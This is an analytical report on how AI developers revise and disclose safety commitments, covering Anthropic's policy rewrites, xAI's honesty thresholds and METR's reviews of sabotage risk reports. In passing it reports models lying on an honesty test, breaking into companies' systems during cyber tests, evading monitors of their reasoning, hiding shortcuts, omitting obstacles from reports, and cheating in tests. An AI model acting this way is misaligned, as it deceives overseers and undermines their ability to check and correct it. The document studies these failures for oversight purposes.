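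The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, records policy changes and apparent violations on a site called Watchtower. In March 2025 it found that Anthropic had deleted from its website several voluntary commitments made with the Biden administration in 2023. Anthropic appears to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then said the company still intended to honour them. Even if Anthropic's plans did not change, the deletion removed a public promise that others could have cited.

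The project's records also help readers interpret some edits. In August 2025, xAI's framework barred the release of a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and that xAI argued the limit didn't apply to coding models. Zhu found that xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general one in June 2026 without announcing the change.

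A developer can also change what a policy requires by reinterpreting it. Gallagher describes OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. Critics thought the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Comparing two versions of the framework wouldn't reveal such a dispute. The Midas Project can record it, while Zhu's rate shows how common unannounced changes are, which a collection of notable cases can't do.

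### The case for listing every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. California and the European Union already require developers to explain revisions, but a company can explain why it rewrote a policy without identifying everything it changed.

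Developers have few good reasons to object to listing the changes between versions of a policy. Both versions are usually public, so a list would reveal no trade secrets or information useful for building weapons. Anthropic already promises to record these changes in its changelog. Its archive of past roadmap goals, which gives each goal's original wording and outcome, is close to the kind of record Zhu wants for policies.

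Outsiders could compare versions of a policy themselves, and language models make that easier. But outsiders need the old text, and developers don't always keep it available. Zhu had to get 14 files from the Internet Archive. Anthropic's compliance document has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

Zhu would accept a redline as meeting the duty. A redline works well for a small revision, but it doesn't separate important changes from trivial ones or indicate whether they tighten or loosen the policy. After a complete rewrite such as Anthropic's version 3.0, it would mark almost the whole document, and a written list of changes would be far more useful.

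A list would depend on the developer's judgment of which changes are material. Anthropic called the changes in version 3.1 "mostly clarificatory", but Zhu classified four of the five as weakenings. Requiring both a list and a redline would let readers see what the developer considered important and check what it left out.

OpenAI will soon have a chance to do this voluntarily. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It has announced some new safety rules in posts, such as the ban on live internet access during frontier training. Unless OpenAI adds those rules to the framework, it could later drop one without changing the document that Zhu's method examines.

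## How commercial interests shape what is disclosed

Developers omit test results, loosen their policies and announce only some of the changes. They may do this for commercial reasons, since a bad result can delay a product and a detailed report can help a competitor. But haste, honest disagreement and the wish to keep dangerous details secret can lead to the same omissions, so evidence of a commercial motive has to come from a company's stated reasons, the timing of its decisions, or the people who took part in them.

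### A base rate from drug trials

Medicine has far better data than AI on how money affects published findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. It used 75 papers, most of which compared many studies. Manufacturer-funded studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies of a drug reported favourable results, about 64% of the manufacturer-funded ones would.

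The manufacturer-funded studies looked no worse on the usual checks of method and did better on blinding, but their conclusions matched their own results less often. A company can run its trials carefully and still make its drug look better by testing it against a weak alternative or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues examined company-funded trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of them. Readers of an AI safety report should likewise ask why the developer chose its tests and comparisons, even if it ran them well.

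The figure of 1.27 can't be carried over to AI, partly because it concerns whether a treatment works. Harms are closer to the subject of a safety report, but Lundh and colleagues had only four papers on them. Their estimate of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, too wide to show a bias in either direction. Companies may also fund trials of more promising drugs, which would explain part of the difference. Nobody has run thousands of independent tests of AI models to compare with the developers' own. The bias in AI could be larger, because drug companies, unlike AI developers, must show their data to a regulator before they can sell a drug.

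### Late reports and trade secrets

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. These labels were convenient because each company decided for itself which models they applied to. Both companies were competing hard and both saved time, but that is only circumstantial evidence of motive, since neither mentioned competition in its explanation.

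Google and OpenAI now publish much more. Google issued a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI writes system cards for cheaper models such as GPT-6 Sol as well as for its flagship. The clearest recent delays were in disclosing incidents. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September 2026, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 test runs and, in July, reported three break-ins by Claude, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A disclosure that follows a reporter's question is fairly good evidence of reluctance, but it doesn't show whether the company feared losing customers, was following its lawyers' advice or hadn't finished investigating.

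Developers explicitly cite commercial reasons for withholding trade secrets. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists intellectual property among the reasons for redacting a risk report, alongside legal obligations, public safety and privacy. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim to justify it briefly, but warns that the justification will often be "very high-level".

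Most trade secrets have nothing to do with danger, so a company can redact text for commercial reasons without misleading anyone about risk. But a reader who sees a redaction marked "proprietary" can't tell whether it covers a training technique or an embarrassing weakness. Anthropic's staff are one check on this, because they can object if the public version misleads. Anthropic had promised to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, but in July 2026 it narrowed that promise to at least 200 employees, saying that some information is too sensitive to share across a growing company.

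### Where the threshold goes

A developer that writes its own safety standard can adjust the standard to fit the product. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which set the protections required for models that could help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons. The revised standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the model. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

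Anthropic's stated reason was that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk, which came mainly from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. That may be correct, but Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, has written that stopping sophisticated insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. His account and the dates suggest that the release schedule mattered, though they don't show that anyone changed the standard for the sake of sales.

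The same release exposed another abandoned commitment. Anthropic had promised to define the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, before it built models that needed ASL-3, but it dropped the promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. The journalist Garrison Lovely drew attention to this in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025).

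A developer can also meet a threshold narrowly. xAI exempted a coding model from its 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, then released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher reports scored 49%. That score could be the result of luck, real work on honesty, or training that stopped once the model met the limit.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on a definition. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if AI could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In July 2026 it clarified that the second condition requires the overall pace to double. Suppose progress without AI help would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5, and AI brought it back to 10. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, because progress would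 be no faster than before.

Anthropic says it wants to detect when AI progress starts to accelerate itself, and that a steady pace doesn't show this. The reason is plausible, and there is no direct evidence of a commercial one. But crossing the threshold would bring stricter promises about delay and, if the report were heavily redacted, compulsory outside review, so the company benefits from a high threshold. The definition may soon matter, because WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That doesn't mean Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which covers capabilities in general and compares their progress with progress before AI contributed much.

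### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026, and the new version has no such commitment.

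Some of Anthropic's promises still apply whatever its competitors do. It has promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish risk reports, and pursue a public list of safety goals that it may revise. It turned its most demanding standards, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

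Anthropic also removed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised that, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, it would write a detailed argument that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Only the higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, remains.

The old promise was always conditional. From October 2024, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards it could relax if competitors were careless, but under the rewritten policy it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it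 has a clear lead. The table lists Anthropic's promises for models that cross the AI research threshold and a more general promise to copy better safeguards.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
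| A competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more to copy | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last situation is probably the most likely, and it is also the one in which commercial pressure to continue would be strongest.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its models were in a "zone of ambiguity", where tests could show neither that they were safe nor that they were dangerous. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the most demanding safeguards might be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while competitors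 were "blazing ahead" would help nobody. CNN (2026) interpreted this as a claim that safety, more than competition, was behind the change, and noted that Anthropic was racing OpenAI to sell AI tools to businesses.

### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

The most detailed defence is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal post published the same day. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and had worked at Anthropic full time since January 2025. A comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* points out that he is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and is therefore the brother-in-law of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

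Karnofsky says he wanted these policies to push companies into building safeguards, test rules that governments might later adopt, and produce agreement about the risks. He argues that making one company stop alone was never their main purpose. By his account, the push for safeguards partly worked. The policy led many departments at Anthropic to cooperate on blocking requests for help with weapons, which he doubts they would have done otherwise. He thinks such pressure works best when a goal is ambitious but achievable.

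Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need the next level of safeguards, protection against states, within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection so quickly without pausing development, perhaps for years. He expected that a pause by Anthropic alone would fail as a warning, because the company would probably have to start it before it could prove any danger. For example, Anthropic strengthened its biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought other companies would see a pause under those conditions as an opportunity.

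Karnofsky says Anthropic's old policy subjected the company's own risk assessments to "distortive pressures". Staff knew that if they declared a model over the next threshold, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company and bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on schedule, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result.

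Karnofsky's admission is strong evidence that the pressure existed, because he worked on the assessments and the admission casts doubt on documents his own company had published. However, it also supports the rewrite he led, so he had a reason to emphasise how badly the old policy worked. The admission is much weaker evidence that the pressure left the conclusions unaffected, because people under pressure are poor judges of whether they resisted it.

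Karnofsky expects risk reports to be more honest now that an alarming conclusion no longer forces Anthropic to stop. That is plausible, but if nothing has to follow from a report, readers have less assurance that the company will act on the dangers it describes. Anthropic also still faces some pressure to play down risks, since customers and investors react to bad news. Karnofsky openly gives business needs some weight, writing in a footnote that Anthropic should not treat them as having almost no value compared with reducing risk, because it would then stop being competitive.

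### The dispute over broken promises

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. He said they had offered it as a firm commitment when he complained that Anthropic had broken an earlier understanding that it wouldn't push AI capabilities forward. He also recalls that they dismissed his doubts when he told them that security against states was unachievable.

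Habryka's main evidence is an exchange with Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and suggested that the critic hadn't read it. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had only been explaining what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change. Habryka compared this to a website operator that assures users it will never share their private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

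According to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic and its staff had used the promises to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. He thought it plausible, but couldn't confirm, that the promises had also helped attract investors. If he is right, they had commercial value before Anthropic had to give anything up to keep them.

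Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the company's early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments seem "much more ironclad" than they were, and said this reflected poor judgement, including his own. He said the policy had played some role in recruitment, though a smaller one than the talk of not pushing the frontier, and declined to discuss fundraising. He still thought the new policy was better, and said that, as far as he knew, Karnofsky had been consistent and reasonable about the commitments from the beginning.

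The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it. Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting the change before it had to break the promise in practice, but argued that it should still lose some trust. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep.

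Critics have a strong case for discounting later promises, whatever Anthropic's motives were. Its leaders may sincerely believe that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, but that belief also protects its revenue, so readers can't tell from the rewrite which consideration mattered more. They do know that Anthropic withdrew an expensive promise as the time to keep it approached, and they should expect other companies to do the same with promises that cost nothing until later.

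### Relaxing safeguards when a competitor does

Several AI developers, including Anthropic, made their safeguards depend on their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 GovAI study by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks took account of marginal risk relative to other companies' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

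OpenAI's clause on competitors is the most explicit. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the situation and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Meta builds the comparison with other developers into its critical threshold. A model reaches that threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model, so a similar model from another company could keep Meta's model below it.

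The reasoning behind these clauses is that a terrorist who can already get help from one model gains little from another. Williams and colleagues argue that this holds only under several conditions:

- **The attacker knows about the riskier model.** Someone unaware of it may try a better-known model first, and succeed only because its maker has lowered its safeguards.
- **Switching is easy.** An open model may need expensive hardware and technical skill, while a commercial chatbot needs neither.
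- **The models don't complement each other.** An attacker may be able to combine two models with different strengths to do something that neither could do alone.

The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second careless chatbot exposes more people to the same harm. The chance of losing control of a model also rises with each additional model. If two models each independently have a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

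Before relaxing its safeguards because a competitor's seem weaker, a developer also has to establish what the competitor's model can do, whether its safeguards really are weaker, and how much overall risk would rise if the developer relaxed its own. Developers find it hard to establish what even their own models can do, and competitors keep many safeguards secret. A company that would save money by relaxing its safeguards has a reason to overestimate the competitor's model and underestimate how careful the competitor is.

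Total risk can rise substantially even when developers accurately judge the risk each model adds. If each new model increased total risk by 5%, and every developer considered that acceptable, the total would be about 63% higher after ten releases (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* attributes this danger to "post-AI" baselines, which include the riskiest models already available. A fixed "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, does not rise with each release. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which compares what a team could do with a model's help to what it could do using only the best AI of 2023.

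These clauses are weak evidence of a commercial motive. Williams and colleagues found no framework that mentioned competitive disadvantage as a reason, although they think companies may be concerned about it. Still, the clauses give companies a respectable justification for safety decisions influenced by commercial pressure. Under Anthropic's current policy, if the company justifies going ahead in a high-risk situation partly by marginal risk, it must describe its competitors' models and safeguards. If that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest.

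### Warnings that also advertise

Commercial interests might also lead a company to overstate the dangers of its models. A warning that a model could help people build weapons implies that the model is powerful, and it may encourage laws that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing "regulatory capture", or bending rules to a company's advantage, through "fear-mongering".

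In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience of corporate claims to conclude that Clark and Dario Amodei mean what they say. He quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff are sincere but called the company hypocritical for benefiting from its warnings while building the technology it warns about. Sacks offered no evidence that Anthropic knew its warnings were false. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary compliance work, which is a little evidence against his charge.

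There is better evidence that a reputation for caution has commercial value. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz liked this way to spread good practices but noted that candidates who want the job have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values. A warning can be right even if the company profits from it, so readers should look for details that a marketing department would have left out.

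### Disclosures and delays that cost something

Recent safety documents contain many details that are unfavourable to the developer. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also said the model more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, that had blocked its work. Google disclosed that it had accidentally penalised a model during training for shortcuts it mentioned in its written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them then rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

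None of these admissions helps to sell a model. The missing-file problem is the most damaging for OpenAI, because business customers need to know when a task has failed. OpenAI softened the news by adding that new instructions in its coding product substantially reduced the problem. The admissions are good evidence that commercial interests don't keep everything embarrassing out of print, but we can't tell from them what share of the known faults reached the public.

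A developer can lose more money by delaying a product than by making admissions about safety. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic had finished a chatbot by the summer of 2022 but held it back for further safety tests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Anthropic's delay probably cost it billions of dollars, but it also helped persuade many people in AI safety that Amodei was more credible than his competitors.

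Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how Amodei held Claude 3.7 Sonnet back in February 2025 for almost a week of biological weapons tests. At the time, he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. The tests found the model less capable than staff had feared. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

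Anthropic's latest delay came around the time its shares began trading. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February rewrite. The statement gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The center had already argued in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that developers were weakening their commitments "as profit incentives grow". The timing drew attention to the statement when investors were deciding whether to buy, but the main facts in it were already public, partly because Anthropic had published and explained its own retreat.

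Twelve days after the statement, Amodei addressed the charge in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it was substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

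The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress. Investors didn't treat the announcement as expensive either. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although other news may have contributed. Accepting such a small loss is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a large one, even if the extra safety work is useful.

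Mowshowitz had set a harder test in April, when he promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period and this significantly hurt the company. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work is unsatisfactory in January. A long extension while competitors released new models would come much closer to passing that test.

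## Risk reports and the outside reviewers who saw the full text

Anthropic used to promise to keep the risks of its models acceptable. Since February 2026, it has promised to describe those risks in a risk report every few months. The public versions omit some passages, so readers can't fully check the reasoning, but the evaluation group METR has reviewed the full text of several reports. METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but found that some of the arguments didn't establish them.

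### What a risk report must contain

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and conduct as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly released model and any internal-only model whose risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

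A risk report must explain which dangers the company considered and why, give test results, and describe the safeguards and how well they work. It must also assess the remaining risk, for each danger and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Finally, it must cover any safeguard that lapsed or changed since the last report, any new model that staff began using in that time, and any published safety goal that the company missed.

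The duty to look back is the most useful part for a sceptical reader, because it can force Anthropic to correct its earlier statements. The duty to assess risk is looser, since Anthropic doesn't have to give a probability. It uses phrases such as "very low" and "low", which Mowshowitz points out have no strict definition.

### Who approves it and who reads it

Anthropic's own specialists draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues and, usually, from outsiders. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then usually make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to represent the public interest. They need approval from the board and the Trust only when the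 argument for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk.

On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

| Reader | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The report and the internal criticism of it | Approve the report and decide what happens to the models |
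| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same material and the decisions, after approval | The Trust can request an outside review |
| At least 200 employees | The full report | Object if the public version leaves out too much |
| All staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted report | Report suspected breaches of the policy |
| Outside reviewers, in a full review | Everything except what Anthropic must remove for legal reasons | Publish a critique |
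| The public | A redacted report that discloses each redaction | Compare it with any published critique |

The four grounds for redaction (legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy) do little to limit what the company can redact. The policy introduces them with "include but are not limited to", and the intellectual property ground covers any confidential business information.

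The people who read the full text are a better check. An employee who thinks the public version misleads can say so, anonymously or not, to the responsible scaling officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must also receive it. Anthropic promises to protect complainants from retaliation, but they would still be complaining to their employer about a document its chief executive had approved.

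### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must arrange an outside review whenever the Trust requests one, though that review may be private or cover only part of a report. Without such a request, a full review is compulsory only if a risk report meets two conditions at once:

- **It covers a "highly capable" model.** Anthropic must have concluded that the model crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.
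- **It is "significantly redacted".** The missing material must be important enough that someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully decide whether they agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the responsible scaling officer, the board or the Trust can make this judgement.

Unless the Trust steps in, a review is required only if both conditions are met. A heavily redacted report on a model that was dangerous only in biology would not require one, nor would an unredacted report on a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers. The first condition depends on Anthropic's own judgment of its models, which an outside reviewer would want to check.

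Anthropic requires reviewers to know how tests for dangerous capabilities can give misleading results. They must also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

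In a full review, Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers assess the reasoning, list their disagreements and judge whether the redactions are reasonable. They also state whether any redacted passage affects those disagreements. They must not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

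Anthropic did not conclude in either of its periodic reports, from February and August 2026, that a model had crossed the threshold, so neither report met both conditions. METR reviewed parts of them, sometimes on terms less favourable to the reviewer than the policy sets for a full review.

### The pilot review

METR first reviewed a report of this kind between August and October 2025. In that pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the material its staff saw that the public didn't: the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about Opus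 4's capabilities.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way meant to hide a dangerous ability and that Anthropic hadn't held back anything a researcher would consider essential. To test the responses, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers. It completed only one interview before publishing and found no substantial inconsistency.

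In one checklist answer, Anthropic told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This mattered because Anthropic treated that reasoning as evidence of what the model was trying to do, and the evidence is less reliable if training has shaped what the model writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic doesn't seem to have been hiding anything, since it found the error itself once METR asked, but a reader of the public version would not have known to ask.

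METR agreed that the risk was very low. It mainly questioned Anthropic's confidence that a badly misaligned Opus 4 would have given itself away. METR thought the model might recognise some tests as tests, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring. It also objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided that certain kinds of sabotage would be too complex for the model.

An earlier draft of METR's review contained 6 significant and 17 minor objections, and the published version contains 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR calls an objection significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim, and critical if it would probably overturn the report's conclusion. METR had no critical objections. The totals fell largely because Anthropic revised its report or answered METR's questions, although some objections in the published version were new.

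METR considered the redactions small and reasonable. They covered training methods, the filtering of training data, differences between models, and the status of internal research. METR did ask Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than earlier models. In response, Anthropic said in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, but it did not publish the estimate. METR could not verify the estimate directly and had to accept many of Anthropic's other answers in good faith, so its methods would not have stopped a developer that set out to deceive it.

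### The Claude Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March. For the review, METR's staff read an internal critique and five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions.

Four of the five redactions were labeled "intellectual property" and one "public safety". METR thought that publishing any of the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. But it found that one passage labeled "intellectual property" contained none, although it was commercially sensitive, and it thought Anthropic could safely have published part of one passage. METR could make these small corrections only because it had read the redacted text.

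METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". One of its two main objections was that Anthropic's tests for misalignment might have missed problems. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 test runs, compared with five for its predecessor, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. The cheating was far from catastrophic, but it suggested there could be more misbehaviour that nobody had found. The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities beyond a survey of 16 employees.

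In the private material, Anthropic disclosed that one experiment in its report had methodological problems and that the model was probably less skilled than the published result suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had noticed.

Anthropic revised the report after reading METR's draft, and METR then withdrew two significant and six minor objections. One of these was that Anthropic had traced the danger mainly to reinforcement learning, the training stage in which developers reward a model for good results, when other stages could also cause misalignment.

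METR published reviews of both versions. In a note introducing them, METR (2026) recommends the first, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. This is sensible advice for readers who want to know how well Anthropic reasons without help, since the revised report includes improvements that METR prompted.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been publicly available for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence of safety, but it didn't exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

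### The survey of sixteen employees

METR examined the survey more closely in May 2026, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research. The danger is that AI takes over scientific work and speeds it up so much that society can't cope. Anthropic's standard tests no longer helped rule this out for Opus 4.6, because the model had reached the top of most of them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey, which asked its staff whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher.

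The sabotage report gave the result as 0 out of 16, but five people had initially answered otherwise. Three thought the model could probably reach this level within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier standard or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR objected in March that "0 of 16" overstated the result. Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers implied danger, and an employee might feel more pressure to change an answer in a direct conversation than in a survey. METR later saw only summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure in them.

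For its May review, METR also received the survey questions and more details of the follow-up, which showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted them as a no. METR (2026) rated the miscount a significant problem. It suggested reporting that one participant hadn't directly answered, and that the other 15, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

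The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assumes Anthropic would make this correction, so it no longer counts the problem as an objection. The correction did little to strengthen the evidence, because the most sceptical answer the survey offered was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the model had a 40% chance of qualifying within three months, all would have chosen that answer. Anthropic could then still have reported that nobody expected the model to qualify, even though a 40% chance would not support a claim of very low risk.

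The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title referred to the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording, more participants, and either an answer option such as "<1% chance" or letting participants give any percentage. It was sceptical even of a better survey, because its own earlier experiments had found that software developers are poor at judging how AI affects their work.

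METR found another gap between the survey and the conclusion. Even if AI couldn't completely replace a researcher, it might run all the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction, which could speed up research enormously. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons research, without explaining why AI research would be automated first.

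METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests suggested this, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Reporting only that an independent reviewer agreed would therefore mislead readers, because the review supports Anthropic's conclusion but should lower their confidence in how Anthropic reached it.

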